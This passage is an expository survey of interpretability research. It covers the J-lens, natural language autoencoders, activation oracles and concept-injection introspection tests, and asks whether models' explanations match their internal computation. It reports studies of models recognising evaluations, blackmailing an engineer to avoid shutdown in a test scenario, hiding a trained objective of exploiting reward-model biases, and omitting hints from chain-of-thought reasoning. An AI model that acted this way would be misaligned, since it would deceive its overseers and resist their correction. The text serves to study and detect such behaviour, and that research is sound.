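Averaging the Jacobian across many texts shows which words the activation tends to make more likely, either immediately or later on. In this sense the model is poised to print those words, though it may never do so. A Jacobian from a single prompt would partly reflect how the model uses a concept in that prompt.

The lens also gives every word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, so the researchers can swap one concept for another. They measure how far an activation extends along the directions for two words, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts for "spider" and "ant" are 5 and 1, they become 1 and 5.

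In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens returns mostly noise, and in the last few it only shows the next token. It can only identify concepts that a single token can express. At any one position, about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the lens, finds that most of the effect comes from a small share of the position pairs. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

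### When the answer is short

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this with 50 prompts that each depend on an unstated fact, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap made the answer that matched the replacement the most likely one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

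Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" also contained a little of the direction for "8", the concept swap could be changing the answer directly, but then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also checked whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of the activation. For each unstated concept, they averaged the activations from several prompts that imply it and split the average into a part that the lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part made up only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the first part fixed.

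Longer chains of steps can be visible too. Opus 4.5 answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 reaches the top of the list first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the calculation.

The model would probably write out some of these steps if the user asked it to show its working. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions at every token, except those for the words the model was about to output. The model then did much worse on questions that depend on an unstated step, but only slightly worse on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, the removal reduced performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately.

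Anyone who reads the question about webs will also think of a spider. The swap adds evidence that the model reached its answer through that step rather than by recalling a memorised sentence about legs.

### When a step has no place in the text

Sonnet 4.5 can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. When it continued "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned ending to choose the words that led up to it.

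The lens can also show a task unrelated to the text the model is writing. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers it showed the ending of "crookedly", and none of the arithmetic appeared in the copied sentence.

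In tests with many such tasks, the target almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't tell the model to think about it. It appeared sometimes when the prompt told the model to ignore it, and more often when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. The model didn't need to use the number seven for anything, so the example shows that it computed the result but not what the result was for.

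Other experiments show that a concept can appear in the lens without affecting the model's output, and that concepts absent from the lens can still affect it. In one, the model read a Spanish passage, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named. When the model was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

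In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all the same width and broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. An empty reading therefore doesn't mean the model lacks the information. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised kind of bad behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

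### A description from an activation

A list of single words can't easily express an idea such as "the user probably speaks Russian". A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three Claude models. Each consists of two further copies of the model. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a description z of a few hundred words or less, and the reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training tries to make this error as small as possible:

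error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that V writes for h

The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if they are perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

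The two copies need initial training because a fresh verbalizer produces nonsense when given an activation. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the point where each passage stopped. They trained V to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and R to do the reverse. They then dropped the descriptions and switched to reinforcement learning. V writes several candidate descriptions for each activation and is rewarded for those from which R best reconstructs it, while R learns from the same candidates. A penalty keeps V from straying too far from its earlier style.

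The error doesn't measure whether a description is true. V and R could in principle settle on a code that only they can read, and in early runs without the preparation, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so they don't seem to depend on such a code. But a false statement in plain English can still earn a reward. For example, if a text is about a Korean dynasty and the description names a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions, the name may help R produce roughly the right activation.

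A true statement can also go unrewarded, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, proved. The training rescales all activations to length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest error that R can reach is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. Correctly describing it as "left or right" rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no description.

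Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to test some descriptions by intervention. They edited a description, converted both versions to activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's own activation:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

In a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "rabbit", and a description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. After the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, the model tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

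In a second test, a hidden system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as "42", without mentioning the reward. The descriptions did include the reward for even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edited description contained no specific number for the model to copy, so this is better evidence than the mouse example that the description had captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

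In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before the tool replied. Attribution graphs supported this, with features for "ends in 91" active while the model was processing the question. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only at the reported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead.

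### Evaluation awareness

Developers invent dangerous situations to test how a model behaves in them. If the model represents the situation as a test, which is called evaluation awareness, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Researchers have mostly detected evaluation awareness when a model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't write down. From each transcript they took 50 random tokens of the model's response, had the NLA describe the activation at each, and used a grader to decide whether any description treated the situation as a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

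The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts for awareness of being tested in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. It wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation, where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the NLA flagged 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The NLA also flagged 16% of the transcripts in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested.

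In ordinary use the rates were much lower. The NLA flagged under 1% of Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data, and 2 of 50 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. Both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. These comparisons matter because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one of every 1,000 descriptions, it would flag about 5% of all transcripts.

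The researchers couldn't directly check whether a model actually believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The NLA's rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

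They also computed a vector for evaluation awareness from the difference in activations between matched prompts with and without a statement that the model was being tested. Adding the vector raised the NLA's rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The verbalizer would be describing activations that contained the added vector, so this test may be partly circular and is less convincing than the rewritten prompts.

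The comparisons between tests are more reliable than any particular percentage. A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model puts the chance of a test at 26%, or that it recognised exactly 26% of the problems as tests. The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA's rate was lower than the written rate, because the NLA was applied to only 50 tokens of a reply several thousand tokens long, and its descriptions often failed to mention testing even right next to a written remark about it. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, since the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation.

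Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer using the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, though asking would take less compute. Their reasons are that a model that rereads the whole transcript may draw conclusions it hadn't drawn while answering, and that its reply might not be honest.

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to test whether evaluation awareness changes what Sonnet 4.5 does. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the blackmail prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words and sampled 180 replies with the change and 180 without it. The share of replies in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13, or 7%.

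This intervention shows that the words in the lens influenced both the model's reasoning and its behaviour. The model still refused in the other 93% of replies, often on ethical grounds, so evaluation awareness only partly explains its restraint. It also usually wrote that the scenario looked artificial, so the NLA study of Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence for awareness without any written sign.

A model answering a chemistry exam question probably leaves out that the question looks like a benchmark because the remark wouldn't help identify a compound. In a safety test, the model could leave it out for other reasons, and neither tool can tell which reason applies.

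The lens also showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails in the blackmail scenario. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as the model considering coercion. But the emails are about an affair and an imminent shutdown, so many of these words would also fit a neutral summary of the plot.

### Replies shaped by training

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began replying in Russian. The prompt included the word "vodka", but the mentions started before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model eventually used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

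The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's real first language as something other than English. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they found some. An altered prompt and the training data both support this explanation, which makes it one of the best-supported NLA findings. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they were the cause.

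Training can also teach a model to keep something out of its replies. Researchers have studied this with models trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever printing it. One way to find the word is to use an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input, along with a question in ordinary English, and answers the question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models to answer questions about conversations, do classification tasks, and predict the text around an activation. In one demonstration, an oracle revealed both that a model was playing Taboo and that its word was "tree".

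NLAs can do this without a question. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 Taboo models with verbalizers trained on the original models, before those models had learned the game. The descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The word never appears in the text, but the text contains hints, and a verbalizer that recovered them from an activation could guess "moon" much as a human player would.

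In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a Taboo model's activation and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. If both models have read the same text, subtraction should remove much of what comes from the text alone, so this is somewhat better evidence that training put the word there.

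A harder case is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model investigate it. According to Anthropic, the investigator found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in under 3% with other tools but no NLA or training data. When the NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model, its descriptions mentioned the scoring systems, but two thirds of the way through they mentioned only particular habits such as adding chocolate. The J-lens gave a similar result. On unrelated questions such as a multiplication, its top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" for the trained model, but neither word for a version without the hidden objective.

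Ordinary assistant training may have comparable effects. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then forced its answer to begin by choosing the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. But right after the forced choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. The signal was much weaker in the base model and when the forced answer was a factual error. These comparisons make it plausible that the signal represents an unwritten objection to the forced choice, though they don't show what effect it had, if any.

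The lens also provides evidence about whether models represent fiction as fiction. When Sonnet 4.5 was playing one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked near the top at the start of its turn. They didn't when it was acting as Claude, and they never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. They also appeared in long conversations where the model had gradually drifted out of its usual role. This fits the idea that an assistant represents requested invention differently from factual answers. However, it doesn't test the case of Ilse Marrant, because a user who asks for a story about a chemist hasn't asked the model to play a character.

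### Invented details and added reasoning

Lek and colleagues checked the descriptions of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They used a language model to split each description into claims and compare these with the target model's input text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were absent from the text or contradicted by it. In one case, the text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

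The same descriptions were still informative enough for a language model, given only a description, to pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Even the invented names, which are all wrong, make it clear that the passage is about somebody's real name, and two of them contain pieces of "Grizzell". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes a similar gap in work by Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

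Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes. In their tests, claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The share of false claims stayed about the same during their training, but it rose as reconstructions improved when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models. Lek and colleagues slowed the rise by using a different reward, which accounts for the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of their average.

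All of these checks compare a description with the text. They don't apply to claims about what the model is doing, such as planning to end a line with "rabbit" or regarding a question as a test. A correct claim of this kind could count as unsupported because it may not appear in the text, and an incorrect one is much harder to catch than a wrong name.

A verbalizer can also add its own reasoning, because it is a language model, often a copy of the one it describes. Given an activation from the question about webs, it could recover the question, work out that the animal is a spider, and report "spider" even if the target model hadn't worked that out. The J-lens has much less room to do this because it only multiplies an activation by a fixed table. An NLA receives one activation at a time, which probably limits how much it can work out, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could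 describe things the activation doesn't contain.

For activation oracles, part of this problem is called text inversion. An oracle may rebuild the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The question also causes errors, because it suggests what a plausible answer would look like. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently answered that users choose a certain phrase because it is easy to remember, which had nothing to do with the reply.

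Problems that the target model gets wrong can help show whether a verbalizer is adding its own reasoning. If the verbalizer describes steps to the correct answer when the model printed a different one, it may well have solved the problem itself. A description of the model's actual mistake would be more believable, especially if editing the mistake out of the description and adding the resulting difference to the activation made the model print the right answer. But if the same edit also corrected unrelated problems, it might just be pushing the model towards a common answer.

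## Do a model's own explanations match what happened inside it?

Researchers would have less need to read activations if a model could accurately report what it had computed. A user could ask whether it had recalled Curie's birthplace or guessed it, and believe the reply. A model's stated confidence is one such report, but it is usually inaccurate. Models also explain how they reached an answer, and researchers can check some of these explanations against the activations.

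### An addition and its explanation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that found the default refusal, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and leads to a feature for "near 92". The other works out the last digit. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

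When the researchers asked Claude how it got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is how children learn to add at school. The explanation is partly right, since both this method and the one in the attribution graph use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1.

The graph leaves some of the computation unexplained, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step somewhere else. But there is good evidence that the last-digit feature does what its label suggests. The feature is also active when Claude predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the sum is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

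Claude's explanation would be a lie, as defined in the section on lying, only if Claude represented it as false, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it did. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, by whatever method worked. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe how they add, and those people mostly carry the 1. A model that did carry the 1 would probably write the same explanation, so the explanation is hardly evidence of the method the model used.

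### Reasons missing from the chain of thought

Claude wrote this explanation after its answer, so it can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after these changes, the model probably didn't depend much on the written reasoning.

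In another common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that an expert chose B. If the model switches from A to B, the hint very likely made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) cites experiments by Turpin, Chen and others in which models including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often didn't mention the hint, so a reader would see an argument for B but not what changed the answer.

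Models also give unfaithful explanations when no hint has been planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and argue for each answer on different grounds. In that case, the arguments probably didn't decide the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better overall but were still sometimes unfaithful.

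Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, suggest why training might make reasoning models' explanations more faithful. Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers. Chat models also learn from reward models, which score responses by what users seem to like, and one used for Claude 2 preferred responses that supported the user's opinion. Such training gives a model little reason to write that it is agreeing to please the user. Rewarding correct answers may instead encourage a model to write down whatever it is using to reach its answer, because models struggle with logical steps they don't write out. These are hypotheses, and a penalty on long responses could have the opposite effect.

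*Lie to Me* reports earlier findings that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning, and that a model can look faithful but still be hard to monitor if it leaves out important factors. Every step in an argument for B can be sound and relevant even if the model would not have made the argument without the hint.

### Is the answer settled before the reasoning begins?

Mirtaheri and Belkin used activations to look for reasoning of this kind, which they call motivated. They gave three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) questions from four multiple-choice tests, with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt that marked the "correct choice", or an answer already filled in as the model's own. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and aligned if it picked that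 option with or without the hint. They discarded responses to the first two kinds of hint whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

The remaining arguments all favored the hinted option, and some were motivated while others were aligned. One probe used the activation from just before the model began its reasoning, and another used the activation from the end. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read the hinted prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano. The late probe did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In a broader test that included cases where the model resisted the hint, the early probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

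The probes could have done fairly well even if the model's answer still depended on its reasoning, by detecting how plausible the model rated the hinted option beforehand. The hints pointed to every option in turn, so on questions the model would have answered correctly without a hint, aligned answers are usually right and motivated answers are always wrong. The probes also learned from many labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A stronger model reading the same text might have solved the questions and identified the bad arguments.

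In a related test, a probe tried to identify the hinted option at each point in the reasoning. When Qwen answered general exam questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Any later token can draw on the hint directly through attention, so the dip doesn't mean that the model had lost it. The probe also did well when the model had rejected the hint, so the recovery doesn't show that the hint decided the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on help cause motivated reasoning.

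Rerunning the question without the hint would give the label directly, as in Oldfield and colleagues' experiment. The probes would be most useful when nobody knows which part of a prompt might be acting as a hint, but these experiments used three known kinds of hint.

### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

An explanation could misdescribe what happened inside a model and still be useful. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it makes the model easier to predict. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question:

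gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and explains that the applicant's income is too low. An observer must then predict what the model would recommend for the same applicant with twice the income. If observers are right in 70% of such cases without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues report that models' explanations help with such predictions.

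This is somewhat reassuring for users, who often care more about what a model will do in the next case than how it computed the last one. It is compatible with the results on hints, because explanations can help on average and still mislead in the cases that matter most to someone looking for a hidden influence. When an explanation leaves out the hint, an observer who trusts it will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint.

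The test also can't show how the model reached its answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would lead an observer to expect correct sums, and Claude usually gives them. The method Claude describes and the one it uses might give different answers only when a step goes wrong. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but a model that combines a bad estimate with the right last digit could get either 85 or 105.

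*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raised a similar objection to earlier tests that compare only a model's outputs. These tests check whether the outputs are consistent with each other, and a pass is provisional because the next change to the prompt might expose an inconsistency. To find out whether a model's report depends on its internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the report changes with it.

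### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activation a after the prompt "Tell me about bread", just before the model's reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

He then added this vector, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream h at one layer while the model answered a question, changing h to h + αv. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

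Another Claude model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept. The claim also had to come before or with the first mention of the concept, because a model that writes "bread" several times and then says it seems to have bread on its mind may just have read its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" was therefore much more informative than a "no". For example, if half of all trials have an injection, and a model notices one injection in five and never raises a false alarm, a "no" is right only about 56% of the time (0.5/(0.5 + 0.4)).

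Lindsey tested whether an injection makes the model more likely to say yes to anything. He injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model didn't say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claims to detect a thought because that lets it talk about the injected concept. When the prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

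The wording of the question mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the injected concept. The results also depended on training. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and the base models he tested did no better than their false-alarm rate would predict.

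In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. A word leaves the same activations whether the model or a researcher put it there, so the model can only judge whether the word fits what came before. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector at the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting it after the word did not have this effect.

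So the reply depended on the model's earlier activations, not just the text. It was also false, because the model hadn't chosen the word, and it sometimes included a made-up reason for thinking of bread. A self-report can draw on a model's internal state and still contain a made-up explanation, like the one Claude gave for how it added.

### What does the model detect?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%, but neither model ever named the right concept in more than 14%. There were no false alarms, but the researchers ran only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so Qwen's true false-alarm rate could still be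 close to 10%.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this view, the models get the concept right because the injection itself makes them more likely to output the word for it.

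Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word, so that the text contained a clue. This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6% to 24% at one layer, but detection never rose by more than about 11 points at any layer. In the other, they stopped the injection just before the model began its reply, and correct identification fell sharply.

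Their controls were less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it reported the feeling of having hands in 29% of replies, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The absolute rates therefore mean little by themselves. But at the layers the researchers trusted, Qwen said yes to the real question more often than to any of the controls, so it seems to detect some injections even after allowing for a tendency to say yes.

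The models may also detect more than they report. When Qwen and Llama denied detecting an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without one, and later layers lowered it again. In those cases, the activations revealed more than the models' answers. The same prompt can also affect models differently. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving the models a document about introspection helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%.

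Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether detecting an injection counts as introspection. In their view, introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the model's report can't come from the input alone. It also requires the model to represent something *about* its own representations, such as that somebody has altered them. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is too large could do well on Lindsey's test without having any such representation. Lindsey accepts that he hasn't directly shown that the models have them.

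In Lindsey's test, an injection was the only thing that made the model's state unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its activations alone. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. The models seem to react to anything unusual, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those might do better.

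*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument in favour of the injection test. A vector for "bread" can lead a model directly to the word "bread", but not to "I detect an injected thought", because the vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. Something in the model has to register the mismatch first. This is a reasonable argument that detection involves an extra internal step, but that step could be the general alarm that Singh and colleagues describe.

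### Labels that a reader can guess

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that don't use injections. Ji-An and others had asked Llama 3.1 8B to label sentences after showing it examples with labels computed from its own activations. The sentences described everyday actions, some of them unethical, and some of the labels came from a probe trained to tell the unethical actions from the others. Llama did well above chance, which could mean that it was monitoring its activations, but a model could also do well by noticing that the labels follow whether the actions are ethical.

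To check, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The resulting direction in the activations no longer matched anything obvious in the text, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For another set of labels, which didn't come from a trained probe, a simple classifier did as well as the model or better using only the embeddings, before any layer had run.

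They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and others. Models in that study had to predict how strongly a false claim in the prompt would compete with a stored fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, by choosing one of three labels. In four comparisons, the models' accuracy was between 42% and 54%. A probe given only the embeddings for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% to 57%.

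These results remove the evidence for introspection but don't show that models lack it. Learning to report a randomly chosen direction from a few examples is hard, and the direction may have no effect on what the model does. People can't report the firing of an arbitrary group of their neurons either, though they can often say whether they are guessing. A fairer test would ask the model to report something that affects its answers and that a reader can't infer from the text.

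### Training a model to explain itself

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its own computation correctly, but researchers can add training that does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability tools to produce correct answers to three kinds of question: what a feature represents, how changes to activations affect the output, and which words in a prompt influenced the output. After training on tens of thousands of these examples, models could answer some new questions of the same kinds.

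A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This is some of the better evidence for privileged access, because the more capable model should do better if the text contained everything needed. But the advantage might instead come from how similar the explaining model is to the model it explains. Lindsey describes work by Song and others in which similar models predicted each other's outputs well, and a model predicted its own outputs no better than this similarity would explain. Training a near-copy of the model to explain it would help separate the two possibilities.

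Models can also report habits they have learned. In an experiment Lindsey describes, Plunkett and others trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, as a buyer might care twice as much about a flat's size as about its location. The model could then state the weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. Since the weights were random, it couldn't have inferred them from how people usually choose. But as Singh and colleagues note, it may have stored a description of its habit during training, which is different from observing a decision while making it.

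Training a model to explain itself might make explanations much easier to produce, but it still depends on tools that read activations. Those tools supply the answers treated as correct in training, so the model can learn their mistakes. Researchers also still need the tools to check whether the model remains accurate on new kinds of question.

### When is asking enough?

Asking a model to explain itself is often enough when someone can test the reply. If a model says that it rejected a contract because a date was missing, the user can add the date and ask again. Asking may also be enough for a long calculation, where the model probably relies heavily on the steps it writes down. It is least reliable for steps the model completes before it writes the next word, as in 36 + 59, and for influences that models tend to leave out, such as a hint. In those cases a fluent explanation can be worse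 than none, because it gives the reader a reason to stop investigating.

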